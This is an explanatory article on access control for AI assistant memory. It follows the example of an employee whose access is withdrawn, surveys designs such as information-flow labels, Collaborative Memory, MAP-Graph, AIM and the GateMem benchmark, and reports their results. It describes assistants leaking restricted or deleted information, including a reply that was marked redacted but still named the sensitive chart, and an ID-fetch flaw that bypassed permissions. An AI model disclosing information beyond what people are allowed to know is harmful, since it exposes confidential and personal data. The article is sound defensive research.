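The company can take Ben off the design file's ACL in seconds, but by then the assistant may have copied parts of the file into its notes. Suppose it wrote these three notes while he still had access:

| | Text | What it draws on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Note 1 | The product costs $60 to make and will sell for $90 | Design file |
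| Note 2 | With a launch budget of $60,000, the product breaks even after 2,000 sales | Note 1 and the budget |
| Note 3 | Ben's slides should give 2,000 sales as the target | Note 2 |

Changing the ACL doesn't affect any of them. If the assistant treats the notes as Ben's because they came from his conversations, he can ask about the product next month and get an answer.

Deleting note 1 wouldn't be enough. Note 2 doesn't mention the price or the cost, but Ben can divide $60,000 by 2,000 and work out that the company makes $30 on each sale.

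*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, recommends information-flow control to builders who can adopt only one advanced protection. In this method, each piece of information carries a label, and when a system combines several pieces, the result gets all their labels.

### Restrictions that follow the information

For notes, this means that only people who may read every source may read the result. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, applies this rule to a personal assistant that talks to several people for its owner. Each memory starts with an audience, which is the set of people who were present when the assistant learned it. If the assistant derives a new item $d$ from a set of sources $S$, the item's audience is

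$$Aud(d) = \bigcap_{s \in S} Aud(s)$$

This is the subset rule again. At the made-up company, the audiences would be:

| | While Ben has the design file | After he loses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Note 1 | Ben and Chao | Chao |
| Note 2 | Ben | Nobody |
| Note 3 | Ben | Nobody |

The software can work this out only if it has a record of what each note came from, called the note's provenance. In Liu's design, ordinary software records which sources went into each item, and the model can't write or change that record. If the model wrote its own list of sources, it could leave one out.

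Keeping such records seems practical. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial memory service that some of them work on. They traced all 50 four-step test chains back to the right writers.

### Notes that fewer and fewer people can read

The drawback is that each new source can shrink a note's audience but never enlarge it. Suppose a company has 200 employees, each document is open to 60% of them, and the permissions are unrelated. A note that draws on three documents is open to about 43 people ($200 \times 0.6^3$). A summary of three such notes, covering nine documents in total, is open to about two ($200 \times 0.6^9$). Real audiences overlap more than this, but a shared memory built by repeatedly summarising earlier summaries will still become less useful to most staff.

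The rule also restricts harmless notes. If the assistant wrote "Ben prefers short slides" after reading the design file, the note would inherit the file's restrictions even though it reveals nothing about the product. A model could judge what each note reveals, but then the boundary would depend on learned enforcement.

Liu suggests keeping information from different sources in separate notes where possible. The assistant could store the product's margin and the launch budget separately and do the division only for someone who may read both. If the information can't be separated, only the smaller of the sources' audiences may read the note. If the software can't identify all the sources, it withholds the note.

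Someone can also release a note to more people. In Liu's design, each release covers one note and one exact group. If the owner releases a note to Ana and separately to Chao, the assistant still can't use it in a conversation that includes both. A release also doesn't carry over to later notes that draw on the released one, so a single decision can't gradually open up everything the assistant writes afterwards. In a company, it would make sense for the owners of the source documents to make these decisions, although they would soon tire of reviewing hundreds of notes.

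### Collaborative Memory

If the software checks who may read a note only when the assistant writes it, people whose permission is later withdrawn can still read it. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares each note's history with current permissions whenever someone asks a question.

The system has several agents, which are language models with access to different resources, such as databases. Two tables record which agents each user may use and which resources each agent may use, and both can change over time. The system saves each note in either a private store for one user or a shared store. Each note has a permanent record of when the system wrote it, who contributed it, and which agents and resources were involved.

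When agent $a$ helps user $u$ at time $t$, it may read note $m$ only if

$$\mathcal{A}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{A}(u,t) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{R}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{R}(a,t)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(m)$ and $\mathcal{R}(m)$ are the agents and resources in the note's record, $\mathcal{A}(u,t)$ is the set of agents the user may use now, and $\mathcal{R}(a,t)$ is the set of resources the agent may use now. If a design agent wrote note 1 and the company stops Ben from using that agent, he immediately loses access to the note, and nobody has to find it first.

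The design gives permissions for resources to agents, so the company can't withdraw one file from Ben alone if he uses an agent that reads several. Suppose a planning agent can open both the budget and the design file, and the company wants to withdraw the design file from Ben. The company could stop him from using the agent, but then he would lose its help with the budget. If the company removes the agent's access to the design file instead, Chao loses the agent's help with that file too.

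Note 2 might also survive that change. The record lists the resources the agent accessed while creating a note, but it isn't clear whether this includes a file the agent knew only through an older note. If the planning agent wrote note 2 after reading note 1 and opening the budget, the record might list only the budget. To be safe, every note should inherit the records of the notes it draws on.

It is also unclear whether the check applies to private notes. The formula covers every note, but Rezazadeh and colleagues mention the check only for the shared store when they describe their implementation. If the software skips the check for a user's own notes, Ben keeps all three of his.

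### Sharing and withdrawing access in tests

Rezazadeh and colleagues first tested the benefits of sharing memory between users. Five users with full permissions asked questions about 609 news articles. Accuracy stayed above 90% on average, and when half of the questions overlapped between users, shared memory reduced calls to the databases by up to 61% compared with separate memories. In another test, four business roles had different permissions. Sharing also reduced calls there, but the researchers had no correct answers to measure accuracy against.

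In a third test, which is closer to Ben's situation, the researchers first added permissions and then withdrew them, and five users asked 100 science questions at each stage. Accuracy rose as users gained access and fell as they lost it. According to the logs, users called only the agents and resources they were allowed to use.

The fall in accuracy is encouraging because a system that ignored the withdrawals should have stayed accurate. The questions were the same at every stage, so the memory probably contained many of the answers by the time the researchers withdrew access. But the test could easily miss a few leaks, because the logs record which databases people used, not whether an answer repeated something from an old note. Rezazadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that their system can sometimes break the policy despite the checks, because it uses language models.

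### Following a withdrawal down the chain

A system can update the affected notes when a permission changes, instead of checking a note's whole history at every request. In Liu's design, deleting a source disables everything derived from it. Removing a person takes them off every stored audience, so the notes remain available to others. Liu didn't evaluate either operation, though both follow fairly directly from the design.

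The update has to reach every later note. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also gives each derived note only the permissions that all its sources share, but its permission check covers only the note's own list and its direct sources. When a source loses its permissions, the software immediately updates the notes that refer to it directly. It finds more distant notes later, when it calculates how far to trust them. Note 2 could therefore still reach the model, at a lower rank, if its record named only note 1. A separate check before the system acts might then stop it.

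On 2,700 synthetic tasks, the system chose exactly the right response 73% of the time. When Wang and colleagues removed the permission filter, the system completed more of its tasks, but all the unauthorised reads they observed went through. Measuring only how well a memory helps people would have missed this failure.

### GateMem

*GateMem* tests assistants with longer and messier histories. It has 91 episodes set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. The average episode has 223 turns and 13 people, who add facts, correct them, change who may know them and ask the assistant to forget things. At 2,218 points, the researchers interrupt with a test question. The assistant knows who is asking and what the access rules are, but not which ability the question tests:

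- Usefulness questions (728) come from people who are entitled to a full answer.
- Access questions (727) ask for something the person may not know. The assistant fails if it reveals the information or doesn't explicitly refuse or redact.
- Forgetting questions (763) ask about deleted information. The assistant fails if it reveals or confirms the information, or doesn't say that it has no memory of it.

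If $U$ is the share of usefulness questions it answers correctly, and $A$ and $F$ are the failure rates on access and forgetting, the overall score is

$$U \times (1 - A) \times (1 - F)$$

An assistant therefore can't make up for leaks by being helpful. These are the results with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, in percent. The last column is the average of the overall scores for the four settings:

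| Memory design | Office: useful | Office: access failures | Office: forgetting failures | Office: overall | All settings: overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history in the prompt | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Retrieval | 74.0 | 29.8 | 9.5 | 47.0 | 37.0 |
| Retrieval with access rules | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 57.0 | 33.6 |
| A-Mem | 79.2 | 31.0 | 11.7 | 48.3 | 37.1 |
| Mem0 | 40.3 | 16.4 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 24.1 |
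| ReMem (better version) | 59.7 | 28.6 | 6.3 | 40.0 | 27.4 |

The last three are dedicated memory systems, and on average they did the same as or worse than a search of the old messages. Giving the model the whole history worked best overall, but it still failed on a third of the access questions in the office setting.

Preventing access failures can conflict with giving useful answers. Mem0 had the fewest access failures in the office setting, probably in part because it answered few legitimate questions. Adding access rules to retrieval reduced access failures in the office without making answers less useful. In the medical setting, it reduced access failures from 25.0% to 10.9%, but the share of useful answers fell from 64.8% to 37.1%.

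The choice of model also matters a lot. With the whole history in the prompt, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was useful 88% of the time in the office setting, but it failed 69% of the access questions and 65% of the forgetting questions. Its overall score was 9.6, compared with 67.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the same design. Newer models may well do better.

Some failures are subtle. In one medical example, a patient's relative asked which of two kinds of chart the assistant was discussing. A-Mem marked its reply as redacted but named the chart anyway, which revealed that the chart concerned a sexually transmitted infection. Assistants also often confirmed deleted facts when asked indirect yes-or-no questions.

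The failure rates may overstate leaks, since an assistant can fail just by choosing the wrong type of response. But the test examines only the assistant's answers, so a system can pass while its summaries still contain deleted information that a different question could reveal.

### Labels and filters in AIM

The software in *AIM*, Microsoft's memory system, filters notes in the search index. A language model first labels each new note as private or public. The index then returns a note $m$ to user $u$ only if

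$$public(m) \;\text{ or }\; owner(m) = u$$

The filter is deterministic, but a model assigns the labels, and it was right 96.0% of the time on a test with 672 interactions from 93 simulated users. If the model labels a private note as public, the filter will show it to everyone. The system was much less accurate at deciding whether to create, read, update or delete a note, scoring 59% on a strict measure and 71% on a more lenient one. If it misses a deletion request, the note stays in place.

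This design would not solve Ben's problem. If all three notes are private, he owns them and can keep reading them after he loses access to the design file. The instructions for the labelling model also give deadlines as an example of public information, so a note about the launch date could become available to Ana, who was never allowed to read the design file. Two labels can't express "Ben and Chao, but not Ana". The index filter is a good way to enforce access decisions, but those decisions should be based on the permissions on the sources.

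### Authority before relevance

Some memory systems lower the ranking of outdated or forbidden notes instead of removing them. Shu (2026), in *Authority Before Utility*, argues that the software should check whether it may use a note before assessing how relevant the note is.

Suppose the software subtracts a penalty of 0.6 from the relevance scores of forbidden notes. A forbidden note with a relevance of 0.95 drops to 0.35 and still ranks above a permitted one with 0.30. A larger penalty would fix this case, but whether a fixed penalty is large enough depends on the scale of the scores. If a new search tool gives scores from 0 to 100, the same notes score 95 and 30, and a penalty of 0.6 only lowers the forbidden note to 94.4.

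Shu tested this on questions about information that users had updated or deleted. Qwen3-8B answered 185 questions, with up to 12 notes in its prompt each time:

| | Remove forbidden notes | Subtract a penalty of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current facts included in the answer | 91.9% | 89.5% |
| Forgotten facts kept out of the answer | 100% | 71.2% |
| Average error | 4.0% | 19.7% |

Removing the notes was clearly safer and did not make the answers less useful. But the penalty had little chance to work. Each of the 200 questions came with about five current notes and seven forgotten ones on average, so nearly all the notes could fit in the prompt whatever their order. The result is better evidence that filling spare room with forbidden notes is dangerous than that a penalty can't work. Shu scaled the scores to avoid the problem with units, and acknowledges that a penalty with a suitable cutoff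 can exclude the same notes.

This experiment replaced the planned one, which had failed its own checks. It used one small model, and the data already identified the forgotten notes, so the test doesn't show whether a system could find them.

Liu's larger experiment had a similar result. Across 10,000 made-up conversation histories, two systems that checked permission before ranking put no forbidden notes into any of 200,000 prompts. Search by relevance alone put at least one into 82% of its prompts. The zero follows from the design, so the effect on usefulness is more informative. When memory held several similar facts about other people, the permission-first systems' top five results included 97% of the notes they should have found, compared with 67% for relevance alone, where forbidden notes took up some of the five places.

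This suggests that the conflict between usefulness and control in *GateMem* isn't inevitable when the notes have correct labels. Liu points out that *GateMem* has no definitive labels for who may see what, so it can't directly test this approach. Producing those labels from ordinary conversations may be the harder part.

The check also has to cover every way an agent can retrieve a memory. In the service that Margalit and colleagues tested, an agent that knew a note's ID could fetch the note even if its permissions didn't cover it, because the service checked only that the agent belonged to the right customer. The operator fixed this during the study, but a company that tested only the search function would have missed the flaw.

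Caches, which save earlier results to answer faster, can also carry information across a boundary if users share them.

### What Ben already knows

Even a perfect memory system can't make Ben forget the $90 price, or take back a summary he printed or an email he sent to a supplier. Withdrawing access protects what he hasn't read yet, including later changes to the file. For what he has already read, the company has to rely on his duty of confidentiality or change the secret itself, which works for a password but rarely for a product about to launch.

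The company can still limit how much the assistant keeps. Instead of note 1, the assistant could store "Ben asked about the product's margin, see the design file" and open the file again when he next asks. This takes a little longer each time, but the answer then depends on the permissions he has that day.
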